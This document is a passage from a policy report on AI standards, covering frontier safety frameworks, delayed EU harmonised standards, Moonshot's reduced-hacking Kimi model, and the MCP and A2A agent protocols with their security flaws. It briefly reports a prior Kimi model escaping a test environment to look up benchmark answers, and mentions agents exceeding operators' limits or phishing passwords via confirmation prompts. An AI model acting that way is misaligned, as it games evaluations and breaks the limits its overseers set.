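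Frontier safety frameworks spread through example and government pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Publishing a framework is easier than following it, so this is a modest result, though better than the prisoner's dilemma would predict for a wholly unenforced pledge. Several of these companies also expected legislation. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

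### Whether adoption changed conduct

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to study the way researchers have studied ISO 14001. Such a study would also need an outcome to measure. US factories report their toxic emissions to the government, but AI developers publish no comparable yearly figure for harm or near misses.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they disclosed about keeping promises they had made to the American government in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models against theft. A company that protected its models well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures openness at least as much as conduct. It also doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have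 done without the promises.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frontier AI safety frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. They measure what companies promised, not whether companies kept their promises, so a company could score low for a vague framework that it follows perfectly.

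Individual decisions are more informative. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and new filters, because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help somebody make biological or chemical weapons. Its framework called for these measures, and it applied them before it was certain they were necessary. This changed how the company released a product, even though the filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But Anthropic wrote the rule and judged when it applied, so this is evidence of a company following its own policy rather than an outside standard.

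In a less encouraging case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the early release had been experimental, but no inspector was responsible for deciding who was right.

Companies have also made their promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that a pause by one developer would achieve little while competitors carried on. In terms of the five-firm games,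 these companies no longer offered to adopt the burdensome part of the standard alone. It is harder to tell whether they would adopt it together, because a firm that secretly prefers to defect can also say that it is waiting for the others.

### How the European standards fell behind

The European standards were supposed to be more demanding than a developer's own promises, since a company that followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline on every topic that mattered for high-risk systems.

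In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to speed up their work on AI standards. They let drafts that passed public enquiry go straight to publication without the usual formal vote, and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. The first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so that month. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the resulting standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from a Spanish engineers' portal, describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI. It arrived almost 18 months after the original deadline. Because it is a process standard, it gives a presumption of conformity only with the duty to run a quality management system.

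Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), negotiators failed to reach a deal at their first attempt on 29 April 2026 but reached one on 7 May. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

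| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, for example toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI deferred some duties by 16 months and others by 12, according to the law firm Cooley. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as did most of the transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The AI Office gained powers to inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for continuing infringements.

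Companies that use high-risk systems, including EU banks, welcomed the delay in the AI Act (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo was dissatisfied, but for the opposite reason to most safety advocates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay gave the EU more time without fixing this.

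### Why the standards were late

The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The Commission gave the committee 709 days to write the whole set of standards. In Simcoe's study, the IETF took longer than that on average to finish a single standard, on subjects its engineers knew well. JTC 21 also had to start before the law was settled. EU institutions did not agree on the Act's main terms until December 2023, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) notes that the final text appeared in July 2024. Committee members therefore had less than ten months with the published law before their deadline.

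Procedure added to the delay. European committees work by consensus among national delegations and have to deal with thousands of public comments on their drafts. CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote, which suggests they thought procedure was part of the problem. But the vote normally takes only months, so it can't explain most of the delay.

The subject was also immature. Engineers have measured leakage current for decades, but they don't agree on how to measure whether a hiring system is fair or how robust a model is against unforeseen inputs. The committee could not simply adopt ISO's standards either. The Commission's research centre pointed out in 2024 that ISO's work on AI risk was largely about risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The first finished standard is consistent with the subject's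 immaturity. It sets out how companies should organise their work, which a committee can specify without settling how to measure anything.

But a committee divided over costs would also finish the management standard first, because that standard commits companies to the least. There are signs of such a conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to postpone the duties by two years. A company that wanted a delay had no reason to hurry the committee, since late standards were the best argument for postponing the duties.

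Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* gives the most detailed account of the politics. It compares CEN and CENELEC, ETSI, and ISO and the IEC, using documents, conference observations and ten interviews. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission intervened in AI standard-setting in ways that it admits were exceptional. Its officials took part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission can also use harder methods, such as withdrawing a body's authority, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that these could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Most interviewees would talk only off the record, so readers can't check some of the claims. But the officials' participation suggests that they didn't think the remaining questions were purely technical.

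A researcher could separate the explanations with Simcoe's method by checking whether drafts that carry a legal presumption take longer than the same committee's technical reports that have no legal effect. To do this, outsiders would need better access to the drafts and the list of participants. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's official watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

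For now, the impossible timetable seems the best explanation for the first missed deadline, because the committee would probably have missed it even if everyone had agreed. The timetable explains the following 18 months less well, and for that period it is hard to separate the effects of immaturity from those of conflict. Late standards were also only one reason for the postponement. The law firm CMS also mentions late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and the committee controlled neither.

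Whatever caused the last delay, companies' incentives matter for the next deadline. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Under that plan, regulated firms on the committee could have postponed their duties by working slowly. The final law fixed the dates instead, so a company now has to comply in December 2027 with or without a standard. This gives it more reason to want one finished, unless it expects the EU to postpone the duties again.

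### Technical agreement and ethical disagreement

Conflict inside the European committee was mostly among companies and countries that share a legal system. American and Chinese engineers have worked together on AI standards for years, even though agreement between geopolitical rivals should be harder. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, asks why technical experts from rival countries readily cooperate on technical AI standards while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The paper attributes the difference to who belongs to the organisation, what issues it works on, and what kind of strategic game its members are playing.

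This fits the distinction between coordination and the prisoner's dilemma. Two engineers who need a common data format both gain from having one, even if their governments are hostile. But when two governments negotiate limits on surveillance, they may want different things, and each may fear that the other will sign and then cheat.

The three factors tend to occur together. Expert bodies usually handle technical issues and organisations of governments usually handle ethical ones, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the people involved make the difference. Von Ingersleben-Seip calls the empirical analysis preliminary. A cleaner test would be to study experts working on ethical questions, or governments working on technical ones.

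Experts from both the United States and China sit on the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which includes consideration of effects on individuals and society. Experts from rival countries can therefore agree on a standard with ethical content, possibly because this one leaves each organisation to choose its own criteria. Governments can also reach such agreements. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Rivals seem able to agree on ethics as long as neither has to change much, which is less useful than agreement on a shared data format.

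### What the two kinds of standard do to investment

If interoperability standards help the firms that adopt them and ethical standards cost them money, investment should respond differently to each. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) tested this with AI standards from international committees that NIST had identified as important.

The model describes firms that must choose between competing technologies and can't easily undo the choice. In a made-up example, an investment costs 7 and will earn 10 if the technology becomes the standard, but only 2 if it doesn't. If the chances are even, the firm expects to earn 6, so it waits. Once a committee endorses the technology, the firm expects 10 and invests. If another committee then restricts how firms may use customers' data and earnings fall to 6, the investment is no longer worthwhile.

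Committees may publish more standards when an industry is already booming, which makes it hard to test whether standards affect firms' spending. Canayaz and Wang therefore looked for something that changed the number of standards but was unrelated to the boom, and chose the rotation of seats on the United Nations Security Council. The Council has five permanent members and ten temporary members who serve for two years, with half of the ten replaced each year. Earlier research had found that countries receive more aid while they hold a temporary seat, perhaps in return for their support. Canayaz and Wang found that the rotation also affects how many AI standards come out of committees led by a permanent member, as countries more or less friendly to that member join the Council. They used the rotation to predict the number of standards, and then related the predicted number to firms' spending.

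| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in investment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI standards from US-led committees | R&D by US firms up 0.24, relative to firms in other countries that lead committees |
| Machine learning standards | Capital spending up 0.22 |
| Data interchange standards | R&D up 0.12 |
| Privacy standards | R&D down 0.61 |

The signs are what the theory predicts. Canayaz and Wang also report that AI standards as a whole raised firms' value by up to 0.14 standard deviations in the first year and 0.46 by the third, so investors seem to have welcomed them on balance.

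The sizes of the estimated effects are more doubtful. The method requires that a change in the Security Council's membership affect firms' investment only through AI standards. But it could also affect aid, trade deals or sanctions, which might alter what a large company invests. International standards also usually take about three years to write, longer than a temporary member's term, so the rotation may affect when a standard is published more than what is in it. All the firms in one country experience the same rotation, so the study has far fewer independent events than firms. The privacy estimate is more than twice as large as the others in the table, which is surprising for voluntary standards.

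One explanation for the fall in R&D is that companies read a privacy standard as a sign of coming regulation. If so, a standard without any law behind it would reduce R&D less. Lower investment is not necessarily a loss to society, since some of the cancelled projects may have depended on using people's data in ways they would have objected to. The study did not look at whether firms followed the standards, and its main results on ethics concern privacy and societal frameworks, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

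### A developer that gave up some capability

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run privately. Moonshot said it had given up some of the model's hacking skill, though no standard required it to, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in later training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

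| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts to the hacking ability of its new Kimi model roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This matches Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", as reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

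Moonshot could have released the stronger version and advertised its score, as a simple prisoner's dilemma predicts, but it did not. The people who benefit are mostly potential victims of attacks, few of whom are Moonshot's customers. This is some evidence against the view that firms won't accept a commercial disadvantage for safety unless somebody makes them.

Moonshot did face outside pressure, however. Its previous model drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. NIST reports that British and American government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. About a week before the release, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. The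 proposal came too late to have prompted the cuts by itself, because a developer has to remove data before training on them, but Moonshot may have anticipated the rules.

The sacrifice may also have been small. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, so it kept the skill that most customers pay for. A firm in the five-firm game would adopt the standard alone if it lost less by doing so than the 1 it gains from its own safety. Moonshot's decision is good evidence that some safety measures meet this condition, but much weaker evidence about measures that would delay a release by months, like the pause that Anthropic decided it could no longer promise on its own.

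A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at helping organisations inspect and secure their own software, which Moonshot itself gave as a benefit of open models. The safety benefit of a weaker model is limited for the same reason that spoofing is hard to stop: an attacker who finds the new Kimi model too weak can download DeepSeek's. The released Kimi model also still solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as the one before it.

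## Evidence from protocols that connect AI agents

Standards for connecting AI systems have spread much faster than standards for managing their risks. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as searching a company's files or placing an order, so it has to exchange messages with other software. Agent protocols specify those messages. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. These protocols are AI's closest equivalent to telecoms standards, so they are a good test of whether an interoperability standard can also spread safety measures.

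### How a request travels

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant what the company's archive has on otters. The assistant contains an MCP client, and the archive runs an MCP server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model reads the list, selects the "search" tool and supplies the word "otters".

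The client then sends the server a web request. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), shows an example from the version released on 28 July 2026. The request contains the protocol version, the kind of action, the tool's name, the search term, and the name and version of the client software. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the model reads before it answers. If the server needs something first, such as the user's consent to a charge, it replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.

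A2A starts with an "agent card", a published description of what an agent can do and how to reach it. Suppose the owner of a Huawei phone asks Celia, the phone's built-in assistant, to start a WeChat video call. Celia reads the card of WeChat's agent, finds that it can start calls, and sends it the task. WeChat's agent does the work in its own way and reports back, without giving Celia access to its model or memory. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the protocol between Celia and agents inside apps, and that WeChat is among the first major apps to connect this way.

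One job can use both protocols. A travel agent program might receive a booking task over A2A and then use MCP to search an airline's database.

### Who runs the protocols and how many people use them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). Google announced A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in late 2025. A2A joined in August 2026.

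David Nalley, from Amazon's cloud business, chairs the new foundation's board. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, counted 97 new member companies in February. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports more new members in May, including government organisations.

MCP's main software toolkits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, but that figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same toolkit repeatedly. A survey by the company Stacklok, cited by Forkast, gives a better indication of use. In it, 41 per cent of software organisations said they ran MCP in production, at least to a limited extent.

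Counts of MCP servers vary enormously with what researchers count:

| What the researchers counted | Number | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the public registry | 21,643 | August 2026 | Kraishan |
| Publicly reachable addresses that look like MCP | More than 21,000 | May 2026 | Censys, cited by Padilla |
| Live remote servers that answered an MCP greeting | 7,973 | Published May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues |
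| Servers confirmed to be in production | 640 | July 2026 | Padilla |

The studies are *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). None of them counts servers on private company networks.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of organisations supporting A2A grew from just over 50 to more than 150 in a year. Declaring support takes little effort, so it matters more that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms.

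These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement by Faveri and colleagues, published in January 2026, that AI systems have no meaningful way to connect directly. They last updated their text in October 2025, when both protocols already existed. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google had launched A2A six months earlier. The statement was more defensible as a description of what companies were doing, because A2A had no stable version until March 2026. By August 2026, the statement was wrong about agents. However, the accounts of A2A in use come from its sponsors, and the number of supporters doesn't measure how many tasks agents from different companies hand each other.

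### Where the telecom comparison fits

Suppose 20 assistants each have to work with 500 services. If every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they write 520 implementations, one for each assistant and each service. A service that adopts the protocol can reach every assistant that supports it, and each new service makes those assistants more useful. This network effect explains why the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could spread without inspectors to enforce its use.

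Rival specifications appeared, as they did in telecoms, but one of the rivalries ended quickly. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into Google's A2A in August 2025, four months after Google announced A2A. The modem makers took about a year to reach their compromise. The stakes were probably smaller this time (a small D in the two-firm game), since both companies mainly sell other things that become more valuable when agents can connect.

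Converters between protocols can also reduce lock-in. A2A's first stable version lets an agent offer its services over several message formats and lets two agents agree on which version of the protocol to use. AI also makes converters easier to build, because a coding agent can write one. An agent that can run commands on a computer may not need MCP. Zhou and colleagues note that Anthropic's guidance now suggests other methods for many tasks on the user's machine and presents MCP as the way to reach remote services. MCP's early lead probably locks people in less than the mobile standard did, because a phone company that left that standard had no such alternative.

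The July 2026 release will test that. It removed the opening exchange between client and server, which breaks some existing software. The theory of excess inertia predicts that many users will stay on the old version. The project tried to prevent this by updating its four main toolkits on release day and promising at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

The market could still split. The consultant Heather Flanagan compares the work of the web's and the internet's main standards bodies in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. But ISO, the IEEE, the ITU and several industry groups are also working on parts of the problem, and iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports another consortium, which could build on the existing protocols or compete with them.

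### Is agent interoperability a point of control?

Pyzyk (2026) argues in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that the US government should build influence over AI through standards, as it did with the internet, instead of pressuring companies such as Anthropic through government contracts.

Pyzyk contrasts AI with the internet, where the US government had the final say over the master list of domain names and addresses until 2016, and sees no similar point of central control in AI. Computing power is becoming a weaker means of control, because people can download capable models and run them ever more efficiently. The leading companies control the models themselves. That leaves agent interoperability, which Pyzyk calls the "leading candidate for a coordination chokepoint".

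Pyzyk is right that agents from different organisations need common rules, and that those rules are easier to influence before everyone has built on them. The comparison with the internet's directory is weaker. The internet needed one master list because two computers can't share an address. An MCP server is reachable at an ordinary web address, so the existing directory already covers it, and it works whether or not it appears in MCP's registry. Padilla needed eleven sources to find MCP servers, and no single source covered the population adequately.

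Writing an open protocol also gives its author little power to exclude anybody. Huawei, which has been under American sanctions for years, built an American company's protocol into its phones. The makers of popular assistants do have the power to exclude, because they decide which servers to admit, and so does whoever issues the credentials that agents use to prove who they are. A government that wanted influence over access would do better to focus on these two groups than on the protocol's author.

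Pyzyk's economic argument also has a gap. Companies everywhere could use the open internet standards on which American companies earned fortunes, so those profits may be due more to American capital and engineers than to who wrote the protocols.

### What the US government has done so far

Pyzyk placed some hope in the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had launched in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: helping industry write agent standards while promoting American leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST's stated aim is to foster industry-led standards, and it has not tried to write a rival to MCP or A2A.

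The work on identity is the easiest to follow. That same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by April. A blog post followed in August and another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. More guidance is due, but companies will not have to follow it.

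ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

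According to the same story, the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it has still issued general guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This guidance does not replace the centre's reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, whose disappearance had worried Congress in August.

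The October document is about agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take and that break their operators' limits. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including building technical controls, checking that monitoring works, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. This is an early form of a process standard, and it depends on the developer's willingness to follow it in a way that a connection protocol doesn't.

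### What the protocols require

A protocol can make some safety features a condition of connecting. If every server refused requests that lacked a valid credential, an agent without one would get no answer, and the network effect would give developers a strong reason to comply. The choice of which features to make mandatory therefore matters a great deal.

MCP started as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version did not require remote clients to authenticate. In March 2025 it adopted OAuth, which lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. Later versions tightened the details. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory since March 2025, whereas Padilla writes that the specification treats it as optional. Both descriptions can be true, because a server may do without authorisation, but one that offers it through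 the protocol has to follow the OAuth rules.

| Feature | In MCP's July 2026 version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every request carries the client software's name and version | The client supplies these itself |
| Authorisation | Optional, but a client that uses it must check who issued its login code | A server can still admit everybody |
| User confirmation | A server can ask the user a question before it acts | The server's maker decides when to ask |
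| Logging | The old feature still works, but new software should not adopt it | Operators decide what records to keep |

The sender of an MCP request can enter any name, just as a caller on an old telephone network could enter any number. A2A now supports signed agent cards, which let recipients check who published a card, but the signature doesn't show that the agent is competent or safe.

Dropping the logging feature is less serious than it sounds, because servers used it to send diagnostic messages to clients and it was never a tamper-proof record of what an agent had done. The July version makes record-keeping easier in one respect, since the action and the tool's name now appear in the outer part of each request. A company can route all its agents' traffic through a checkpoint that records every call and blocks forbidden ones without reading the messages' contents.

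User confirmation is probably the most useful of these features for preventing accidents. The database company Supabase plans to use it to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. But NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and that an agent could use the same mechanism to ask for passwords. MCP's documents warn against using it for sensitive information, but a server can ignore that warning.

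### Security problems in deployed servers

Of the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 40.6 per cent let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30.5 per cent used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations that exposed nothing sensitive, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

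The researchers then examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample was not representative, because the best-protected servers were the least likely to be tested. The researchers started from 1,118 servers that let new clients register automatically, but strict company access controls kept them out of 316.

Padilla tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities, some of which could expose a database or a company's internal network. Almost 92 per cent of the servers lacked OAuth, though some may have used keys instead. Of the servers running at one check, 41.6 per cent were gone three days later. Many MCP servers are evidently short-lived experiments, which partly excuses their weak security but makes them hard to certify.

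Servers also change after people have decided to trust them, so an auditor who approved one version would know little about the next. Among registered servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised between versions, 40.6 per cent without announcing it. Most of these changes may be ordinary updates. But 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host while keeping the same identity, and MCP doesn't alert clients that have already installed the server.

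The incentives resemble those behind optional security in older internet protocols. An unprotected server connects as well as a protected one and takes less work to set up. The owner bears some of the risk, which should make MCP security easier to improve than source address validation. But much of the harm falls on the people whose records are behind the server. Responsibility for security is also easy to pass to someone else. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a typical deployment can involve a user, a host application and several clients and servers, often across different organisations.

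The protocol's maintainers can still do a lot. Zhou's team found flaws in automatic client registration at 96.6 per cent of the servers it tested, and the July version begins to phase that method out. If the main toolkits turned authentication on by default, new servers would have it unless a programmer deliberately turned it off, much as cable networks got address filtering with their modems. NIST similarly argues in its post that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

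### What a connection protocol cannot govern

Suppose two developers release models that can both use MCP. One developer spent three months testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the other did no such tests. When the models search the archive for "otters", they send identical requests. The server can't tell which model was tested and doesn't need to, because the search works equally well for both.

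A future version of the protocol could add a field in which the client states that its model has passed a test. The server could check that the field was there, but not that the test took place or was any good. Somebody outside the protocol would have to test the model and certify the result, and servers would have to refuse clients without a certificate. The protocol would carry the certificate much as phone networks carry signed caller grades, and phone companies often give the top grade to robocalls.

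Some harm never passes through the protocol. A model can explain to its user how to culture a pathogen without sending an MCP request, and a downloaded copy run without tools sends none either. Other harm can occur even when an agent follows the protocol. For example, an agent with permission to edit a company's files can wreck them.

A protocol can limit the damage an AI agent causes. An agent that can only read an archive can't delete it, however the agent was trained. Permissions that expire after an hour are less useful to a thief, and a record of each call helps investigators afterwards. These protections work whether the harm is accidental or deliberate, so they are worth having even though they don't change the model.

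### A shared format for reporting risk

Wasi and colleagues propose a different way to add safety to an interoperability standard, using the machine-readable label mentioned earlier, which they call an AI risk manifest. Their example manifest, for a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, lists the system's purpose, the source of its data, two fairness scores, the carbon emissions from training and its category under the EU's AI Act. It also lists a limitation, that nobody has validated the system for children.

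The manifest would make paperwork compatible, so a developer that sells in Europe, the United States and China could describe its system once instead of three times. Developers with customers in many countries would save the most work in total. Wasi and colleagues expect small firms to benefit especially, because duplicate assessments take up a larger share of their budgets. Buyers could compare products faster. As more buyers used the format, developers would have more reason to supply it, so the manifest could well spread through network effects.

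But the developer may still choose what to measure. The sample manifest gives a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87, which means one group gets the favourable result 87 per cent as often as another. Another developer could instead report whether its system makes mistakes equally often for both groups. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Wasi and colleagues would make developers name their measure and explain the choice. Software could read both manifests, but a buyer still couldn't use them to rank the two products.

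The proposal sets out common metrics for bias, energy use and the origin of data. It gives security weaknesses and possible misuse their own fields, but no common test for comparing two models' ability to help with a cyberattack. The manifest would therefore standardise the reporting of the most dangerous capabilities before anyone had agreed how to measure them.

Wasi and colleagues also acknowledge that a digital signature can prove that nobody altered a score after the developer signed it, but not that the developer tested the system fairly. They propose that independent auditors rerun the tests on the same data, that buyers or regulators spot-check live systems, and that certifiers withdraw certificates when a system's behaviour departs from its manifest. These measures would help, but the format doesn't provide them. Someone has to pay the auditors, give them access and ensure that losing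 a certificate has serious consequences.

A common format could make that enforcement cheaper. If manifests let the same number of inspectors check five times as many systems, a much smaller penalty would deter cheating, as in the five-firm game. Without a penalty or buyers who demand good scores, a developer would lose nothing by scoring poorly.
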